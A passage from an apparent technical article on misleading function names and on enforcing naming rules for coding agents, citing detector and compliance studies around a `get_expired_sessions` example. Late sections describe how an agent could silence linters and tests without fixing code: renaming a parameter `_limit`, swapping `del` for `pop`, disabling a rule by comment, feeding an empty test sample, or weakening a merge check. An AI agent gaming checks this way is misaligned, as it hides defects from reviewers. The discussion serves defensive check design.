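The researchers trained it on about 390,000 real name-value pairs, which they assumed were mostly good, and an equal number of artificial bad ones. To create a bad pair, they gave a name a value of a type that rarely or never occurred with it. This worked better than choosing values at random, which often produced pairs that made sense, such as the name `num` with someone's age.

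Nalin found simple but real mistakes. One program stored the number 2.5 in a variable called `name`, and another stored True or False in `file`. Of Nalin's 30 most confident warnings, 21 identified misleading names, two identified wrong values under good names, and seven were false alarms. A type checker found one of the same problems, and a popular linter found none.

Eleven developers also rated 40 pairs, 20 that Nalin had flagged and 20 that it hadn't. They found 16 of the flagged pairs and five of the others hard to understand, which gives a precision of 80% and a recall of 76%. The recall figure depends on half the sample being flagged pairs. Nalin raised warnings in only 3.8% of the files in its test data, so if a quarter of all unflagged pairs are hard to understand, as in the sample, it misses most of the hard-to-understand pairs.

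Nalin would probably find few problems in the session function. It checks variables, not function names, and 100 is an ordinary value for `limit`. It might flag `expired` because variables with that name often hold True or False, but here it holds a list, which is harmless.

A test that compares the store before and after the call would catch more:

```python
before = dict(store)
result = get_expired_sessions(store, now, limit=2)
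assert store == before
assert len(result) <= 2
```

With three idle sessions in the store, the function fails both checks. The first check could be applied to every function whose name starts with "get", but it would wrongly flag functions that save a result for later use. This version would also miss changes inside a session, because it copies only the outer dictionary. Someone also has to work out what each name implies and supply data that exposes the difference between the name and the code's behavior.

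### Correct names in the wrong place

Detectors have found faults in real projects where the code used a well-chosen name in the wrong place. *WitheredLeaf* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from a function that prepares web addresses. One line read `params_quoted = quote(query)` when it should have used `params`. The mistake had gone unnoticed for about seven years.

The WitheredLeaf system hides one name at a time and has a small model fill in the blank. If the prediction differs from the original, a larger model predicts the name too. GPT-4 examines only the places where both predictions differ from the original. This filtering matters because GPT-4 alone, given a simple prompt, reported bugs in all 66 functions in a sample from popular projects, where real bugs of this kind should be very rare.

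The design uses several filters in sequence because wrong names are rare. Suppose one name in 500 is wrong, and each filter passes 90% of the wrong names and 20% of the right ones. If the filters make independent mistakes, the share of wrong names among those that remain rises from 0.2% to 0.9% after one filter, 3.9% after two and 15% after three. However, the three filters together also discard 27% of the wrong names.

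WitheredLeaf found 123 new flaws in 154 popular Python and C projects. The researchers submitted 69 fixes, and the projects had merged 27 by the time of publication. WitheredLeaf's precision was about 24%, compared with under 1% for GPT-4 alone, but that still meant roughly three false alarms for each real flaw.

WitheredLeaf would not catch the misleading name in the running example, `get_expired_sessions`. It skips names where functions, parameters and variables are defined, and this name is wrong in its definition. Every call to the function uses the name the programmer intended. A fill-in-the-blank model would also have less evidence at the definition, because a misused name usually conflicts with the surrounding code, while a misleading one may fit it perfectly.

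### Carrying a corrected name through a codebase

Once a developer accepts an alarm, the editor's rename command can update the function and the calls it can find, but the developer has to decide separately about related names. *Propagating Developer Intent through Agentic Coordinated Refactoring* (Bellur, Ullah and colleagues, 2026) studied 249,000 renames in 100 Java projects and found that 57% happened alongside related ones. A typical group had five renames in four files. Thirty developers who had recently made such changes reported spending an average of 34 minutes on them.

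In one case, developers of the data-processing system Flink renamed the concept "join hint" to "query hint". They changed 24 names across 39 files but deliberately kept the names of public methods such as `getAllJoinHints`. When the researchers gave the same task to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, it made six of the 24 renames.

Bellur and colleagues built CoRenameAgent, a tool that starts from one rename by the developer and infers a pattern, such as "join" to "query". It proposes matching changes for the developer to accept or reject, and it treats rejections as exceptions to the pattern, such as leaving public methods alone. The tool then searches related files and makes the accepted changes through the editor's rename command, which blocks invalid ones. The table shows results on 157 groups of recent renames.

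| Tool | Proposed renames that were right | Needed renames that it found |
|---|---|---|
| RENAS, which analyzes links between parts of the code | 10% | 35% |
| o4-mini, limited to one file | 46% | 17% |
| Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, with GPT-5.4-mini | 28% | 73% |
| CoRenameAgent with o4-mini | 45% | 53% |

CoRenameAgent had an advantage in this test because a simulated developer correctly accepted or rejected each of its proposals, while the other tools got no such help. RENAS also ran without errors on only 75 of the groups. The comparison still shows how easily an agent can rename too much. OpenCode, another coding agent, once replaced "doc" with "document" throughout a project, making over 3,700 unnecessary renames.

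A developer might rename the session function `remove_idle_sessions`. The editor would update the monitoring page's call, but it could leave the old words in test names, comments and the scheduler's settings file. The page's own function, `count_expired_sessions`, would then contain `len(remove_idle_sessions(...))`, which makes it much easier to see that the function wrongly deletes the sessions it counts. A tool that renamed this function `count_idle_sessions` would make the vocabulary consistent but would not fix the bug.

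## Enforcing naming rules on coding agents

A project can enforce naming rules at several points, from the agent's context file to the final human review. Only a rule requiring names to match what the code does would have caught the misleading `get` in `get_expired_sessions`.

### Rules on form and rules on meaning

A rule on form concerns only the text of a name, such as its case, length, banned words or required first verb. A linter can check such a rule by comparing the name with a pattern or a list. A rule on meaning concerns both the name and the code, for example "a function whose name starts with `get` must not change data".

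The running example passes even a strict set of rules on form:

| Rule on form | What the linter finds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lowercase words joined by underscores | `get_expired_sessions` | Pass |
| Two to four words in a function's name | Three words | Pass |
| An approved verb comes first | `get` | Pass |
| No banned words such as `data`, `tmp` or `info` | None | Pass |
| No single letters or abbreviations | None | Pass |

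Rules on form can even favor the wrong name. If `evict` were missing from the list of approved verbs, the linter would reject the accurate name `evict_idle_sessions` and accept the misleading one.

A linter can enforce part of a rule on meaning if someone translates the rule into a pattern in the code. This Python check reports any function whose name starts with `get_` and that deletes something from one of its parameters:

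```python
import ast

def deleting_getters(source):
    for func in ast.walk(ast.parse(source)):
        if isinstance(func, ast.FunctionDef) and func.name.startswith("get_"):
            params = {p.arg for p in func.args.args}
            for node in ast.walk(func):
                if isinstance(node, ast.Delete):
                    for target in node.targets:
                        owner = getattr(target, "value", None)
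                        if getattr(owner, "id", None) in params:
                            yield func.name
```

The check reports `get_expired_sessions` because it contains the line `del store[key]`. It would miss `store.pop(key)`, which removes the same session, and a deletion inside another function that this one calls. More patterns would catch more cases, but no program can be correct for all possible code. The remaining cases need tests that run the code, or a person's judgment.

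### Naming rules in context files

The easiest place to put a naming rule is the context file, which the agent's software loads at the start of a session. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (Zarzycki, 2026) examined 22,854 popular, active GitHub repositories in October 2026 and found an AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md file in 26.3% of them. Of those, 74.4% (about one in five of all the repositories examined) had at least one rule on code conventions and quality.

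The 74.4% figure is rough because language models sorted the instructions by subject. When Zarzycki sorted 60 of them by hand, the models' choice of broad subject matched his for only 43% to 50%. Code conventions also include much more than names, and the census counts naming only as part of narrower categories. Of the 2,586 files with rules on writing tests, for instance, 10.3% required something about the tests' names, descriptions or comments.

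*Beyond the Prompt* (2025), a study of rule files for the AI code editor Cursor, likewise groups naming with formatting and other style rules. No one seems to have counted how many projects have naming rules, or how many of those rules concern what names mean.

The naming rules researchers quote are mostly about the form of names. *Agent READMEs* (2025) quotes a context file that requires agents to use `snake_case` for Python functions, `CapWords` for classes and `UPPER_SNAKE_CASE` for constants. These are Python's usual conventions, so a model would probably follow them without the file. It would be more useful to define what a word such as `get` means in the project, because a model can't reliably infer that otherwise.

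Many projects may rely on written instructions alone. *Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs* (2026) cites work by Galster and colleagues, who identified eight ways to configure coding agents. Context files were the most widely adopted, and fewer than 20% of the projects used the more advanced methods. Some of those projects presumably also had ordinary linters, which aren't part of an agent's configuration.

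### Whether agents follow the instructions

Putting a rule in a context file guarantees only that the model receives the text. In *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026) measured whether coding agents follow such instructions, using 621 versions of context files and 6,541 commits by Copilot, Claude Code and OpenAI Codex. One language model extracted the instructions, and another wrote a script to check each one. The researchers ran the scripts on commits that touched the relevant types of file and were able to evaluate 2,053 instructions.

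Agents followed 54.4% of these instructions in every relevant commit, 37.3% in none, and 8.3% in only some. Small samples explain some of this split, because half of the instructions had three or fewer relevant commits, and an instruction with only one must score either 0% or 100%. But even among instructions with at least five relevant commits, agents followed 86.2% either every time or never. So a team that sees an agent format names correctly can't assume that it also follows the team's rule about verbs.

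Voria and colleagues don't report a separate rate for naming. The closest category is "implementation details", where agents followed the average instruction in 63.6% of relevant commits, compared with 49.2% for instructions about testing. When designing their method, the researchers considered writing one shared script for all instructions on the same topic, but found that one naming instruction might require `camelCase` for methods while another required `snake_case` for file names.

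Several features of the method could distort the results for naming rules in particular:

- The researchers checked 94 of the scripts by hand and found that 27 didn't implement their instruction correctly. The most common fault was treating an example as a requirement. Given the rule "use descriptive names such as `userCount`", a script of this kind might look for a variable called `userCount`.
- The scripts read the whole of each changed file, so an old, badly named function could count against an agent that had edited a different part of the file.
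- Most of the scripts reported success if they found nothing relevant to check, which could make agents look more obedient than they were.
- The study had no comparison with agents that hadn't received the instruction. An agent that writes `snake_case` in Python may simply be doing what most Python programmers do.

Copilot followed the average instruction in 66.0% of relevant commits, compared with 52.2% for Claude Code and 51.2% for Codex. The agents' context files contained different mixes of instructions, so the gap may not be due to the agents themselves.

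The wording of an instruction also affects whether agents follow it. Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?*, tested four wordings of one rule in the context files of 86 programming tasks. The rule required the comment `# @tracked` under the first line of every Python function that the agent added or changed. The table shows how often the agent put the comment in every function that needed it.

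| Model | Direct instruction | With a reason | Conditional ("If you add…") | Prohibition ("Never add… without") |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 78.0% | 77.2% | 64.2% | 70.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 71.6% | 49.4% | 35.6% | 17.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 6.7% | 20.4% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 1.3% | 0.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

The conditional wording did worse than the direct wording with every model, though for Qwen3-Coder-Next the differences could easily be due to chance. Tsuchida and colleagues suggest that an agent must first judge whether the condition applies, which makes the rule easier to overlook. Earlier work they cite found no effect from the length of the context file or the rule's position in it.

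This is a problem for rules about what names mean, because people naturally write them as conditions or prohibitions, such as "If a function deletes data, never start its name with `get`." A direct version would be "Start the name of every function that deletes data with `remove` or `evict`." It is uncertain whether that would work better, because the experiment used only one sentence for each style and tested a comment rather than a name. An agent can add a fixed comment without understanding the function, but to follow the rule about `get` it has to work out what the function does.

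Adding a reason to a rule made no significant difference to compliance for Claude Opus 5, lowered it for Claude Sonnet 5 and raised it for gpt-oss-120b. These results don't show that giving reasons generally improves compliance. Zarzycki found that 74.0% of directives in context files give no reason. Adding one might still help people decide later whether to keep the rule.

### A glossary of approved words

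People rarely choose the same name independently, partly because they use different words for the same concept. A project glossary sets those words in advance. Long before coding agents, Caprile and Tonella's *Restructuring Program Identifier Names* (2000) proposed standardizing names with a fixed vocabulary of concepts and grammatical rules for arranging the words.

Deißenböck and Pizka, in *Concise and Consistent Naming* (2005), turned the idea into a formal model. In a consistent project, every concept has exactly one name and every name refers to exactly one concept. Suppose that part p of a program implements concept c, and that n(c) is the approved name for c. The model then sets two standards for the name of p:

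- **Correct:** name(p) is n(c) or the approved name of a more general concept.
- **Concise:** name(p) = n(c).

Their example is a function that lists every possible ordering of some items. The name `p` is incorrect because it doesn't name any relevant concept. `transformation` is correct but not concise, since a permutation is only one kind of transformation. `permutation` is correct and concise.

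For the session function, a glossary might define `get` as "read without changing anything" and `evict` as "remove and return". A name that starts with `get` is then incorrect, because the function evicts sessions and reading without changing anything is not a more general kind of eviction. But a person or a tool still has to recognize the eviction. Deißenböck and Pizka accept that no tool can fully check correctness, because it depends on meaning.

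They describe CloneDetective, a program of about 13,000 lines that had no such glossary and was written mostly by students. Its code used eight names, including `x`, `pos`, `apos` and `relativePosition`, for positions that could be absolute or relative. Students extending the program couldn't tell which kind a variable held and spent long sessions debugging to find out.

CloneDetective also had outdated variable names. The program originally compared lines of text, and a later version compared more general "units", but many variables kept the name `line`. This caused little trouble until someone brought back line-by-line comparison as an option, and `line` then sometimes meant a line and sometimes a unit. An agent that changes a concept in one file and leaves the old word elsewhere could create the same confusion.

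Deißenböck and Pizka built an identifier dictionary for the Eclipse code editor to help developers keep names consistent. It collected every name in a project, let developers add descriptions and suggested existing names as they typed. It also warned about names used with different types and names declared but never used. The second warning should catch the ignored parameter `limit`, but neither would catch `get`. The researchers had not yet used the dictionary in a real project.

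In a 2013 doctoral thesis, Abebe catalogued recurring faults in the wording of identifier names and built tools to detect them. Correcting the faults significantly improved automatic searches for the code that implements a given concept. Coding agents also search for code by name, so they might benefit too.

The glossary can be a short text file, with an instruction in the agent's context file to read it. Combined with a linter, it can guarantee that every function name starts with an approved verb, but not that the verb is the right one. `get` would be in almost any glossary, and an agent could choose it without reading the definition. If the glossary goes out of date, the linter will enforce words the team no longer uses.

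### Linter feedback while the agent works

An agent can run a linter after an edit and correct any flagged names before anything else depends on them. Developers can ask for this in the context file. Voria and colleagues cite an experiment by Gloaguen and colleagues in which agents used tools much more often when the context file named them. But the finished code doesn't show whether the agent ran the linter. A more reliable option is a hook, a script that runs automatically at a set moment, such as after each edit or before each commit.

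If the hook covers every changed file, the agent will learn about every name that breaks a rule on form, but it may still respond badly. Suppose the linter reports that `limit` is unused. The agent could write the two missing lines that apply the limit, or it could rename the parameter `_limit`, because many linters treat a leading underscore as marking a parameter intentionally unused. Either change would remove the warning, but the renaming would break any call that passes `limit=50` by name, and the function would still return every idle session.

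An agent could just as easily silence the check for getters that delete items by replacing `del store[key]` with `store.pop(key)`, or by adding a comment that turns off the rule for that line. A useful error message would therefore explain the fix as well as the problem: "This function removes items from `store`. Use `evict` in its name, or stop removing them."

### Checks before merging

Many projects use continuous integration, in which a server automatically checks each pull request and can block the merge if a check fails. Unlike a hook on a developer's machine, these checks also cover changes from contributors who have set up their agents differently.

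Voria and colleagues argue that developers should back up context files with automated checks of this kind, because looking at a few instructions reveals little about the others. They also tentatively suggest moving workflow rules, such as commit message format, from prose into hooks and server checks. Their own scripts show that a model can write many such checks, but about three in ten of the accepted scripts were wrong, so a person should read each check before it blocks anyone's work.

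A naming check on the server guarantees only that no name that fails it can enter the project, provided that nobody can bypass the server and the agent can't weaken the check in the same pull request. A project can prevent the agent from weakening the check by requiring a person to approve any change to it. If the check covers every name in a file, an agent that fixes one line of old code may have to rename dozens of functions, so it is safer to start by checking only new and changed names.

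Barnes, an astronomer, describes a project that enforces naming this way. Barnes (2026), in *Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research*, presents vaibify, a tool that isolates coding agents from the rest of a researcher's computer and tracks the files they change. Agents wrote all of its code, which includes over 160,000 lines of Python, under these naming rules:

- Each name starts with lowercase letters that indicate a type, and every word after them starts with a capital. Programmers call such type prefixes Hungarian notation.
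- Every function's name starts with "f" and includes a verb.
- Words appear in full, without abbreviations or acronyms.

About 35 style tests enforce these and other conventions, and the server blocks any merge that fails one. The rules apply only to vaibify's own code. Researchers who use the tool can put their own naming rules in their instruction files.

Barnes reports from personal experience that this approach "maximizes readability". The project has no version with other names for comparison, and Barnes also reports never opening a source file while the package was built, so it is hard to know how much reading the judgment is based on. Barnes also argues that models handle code more easily when it resembles their training data. By that argument, full words should help models, but type prefixes might hinder them because they are unusual in Python.

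The session function could be named `flistGetExpiredSessions` and pass rules like these, even though it deletes the sessions. The prefix correctly indicates that the function returns a list, the name includes a verb, and every word is spelled out.

Rules about what names mean can also run on the server, as tests or as tools such as IDEAL. Peruma and colleagues wrote in 2021 that they built IDEAL partly because ordinary code editors didn't detect conflicts between names and code. General detectors raise too many false alarms to be used to block merges, so their results work better as comments for a reviewer.

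### Human review of public names

A large AI-written change has too many names for a person to judge them all, but a person can reasonably check the public ones, which are the hardest to correct later. Parameter names deserve as much attention as function names because readers rely on them heavily.

A script can list the new public functions in a pull request along with their parameters. Using only this list, the reviewer writes down what each function should do, then compares the answer with the code or its tests. For `get_expired_sessions(store, now, limit)`, a typical answer would be "returns up to `limit` expired sessions". If the function also deletes sessions, the `del` line should stand out when the reviewer looks for anything the answer doesn't mention.

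This procedure guarantees only that someone looked, and the reviewer might still skip the comparison or glance at the code and see what the name led them to expect. Reviewers may also disagree about which names are acceptable, although a glossary gives them a definition to refer to. Projects differ on whether reviewers should comment on naming and style at all. Among the 401 context files with rules on code review in Zarzycki's census, 7.0% required attention to style, naming, formatting or readability, and 7.7% discouraged it.

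### An example rule set

A small Python project could put these instructions in its context file. They are direct instructions where possible, in view of the wording experiment:

```
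## Naming
1. Write function, parameter and variable names in snake_case.
2. Start every function name with a verb from GLOSSARY.md.
3. Replace the names data, tmp and info with specific ones.
4. Use every parameter you declare.
5. Reserve "get" for functions that leave their arguments unchanged.
6. Reserve "limit" for the maximum number of items returned.
7. List new public functions in the pull request, with one
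   sentence on what each returns and what it changes.
```

Each instruction has its own check:

| Rule | Check | When it runs | Result for the session function |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. `snake_case` | Linter pattern | After each edit and before merging | Passes |
| 2. Glossary verbs | Linter compares the first word with the list | After each edit and before merging | Passes |
| 3. Banned names | Linter compares names with a list | After each edit and before merging | Passes |
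| 4. Used parameters | Linter's unused-parameter check | After each edit and before merging | Fails because of `limit` |
| 5. Meaning of `get` | The check on deleting getters, then a test | Check after each edit, test before merging | Fails because of `del` |
| 6. Meaning of `limit` | Test with more matching items than the limit | Before merging | Fails |
| 7. Public names | A person compares the sentence with the name and code | Before merging | Depends on the reviewer |

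The test for rule 5 can cover every getter in the project. `GETTER_CASES` is a list of functions, each with sample arguments:

```python
@pytest.mark.parametrize("getter, arguments", GETTER_CASES)
def test_getters_change_nothing(getter, arguments):
    before = copy.deepcopy(arguments)
    getter(*arguments)
    assert arguments == before
```

The test copies the sessions as well as the dictionary that holds them, so it also detects changes inside a session, provided Python compares sessions by their contents. If an agent adds `get_expired_sessions` to the list with an empty store as its sample, the function has nothing to delete and the test passes. A person should therefore check that each sample gives the function something it could change.

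This version of the function passes all the automatic checks:

```python
def evict_idle_sessions(store, now, limit):
    evicted = []
    for key, session in list(store.items()):
        if len(evicted) >= limit:
            break
        if now - session.last_seen > 30 * 60:
            evicted.append(session)
            del store[key]
    return evicted
```

An agent could also have gotten around rule 5 by changing `get` to `fetch` and leaving the deletion in place. Rule 2 prevents this only if `fetch` isn't in the glossary. So the glossary should leave out near-synonyms of `get`, along with vague verbs such as `process` and `handle`, which would fit almost any function. If it includes other verbs that imply no change, such as `count` or `find`, functions named with them need the same test as the getters.
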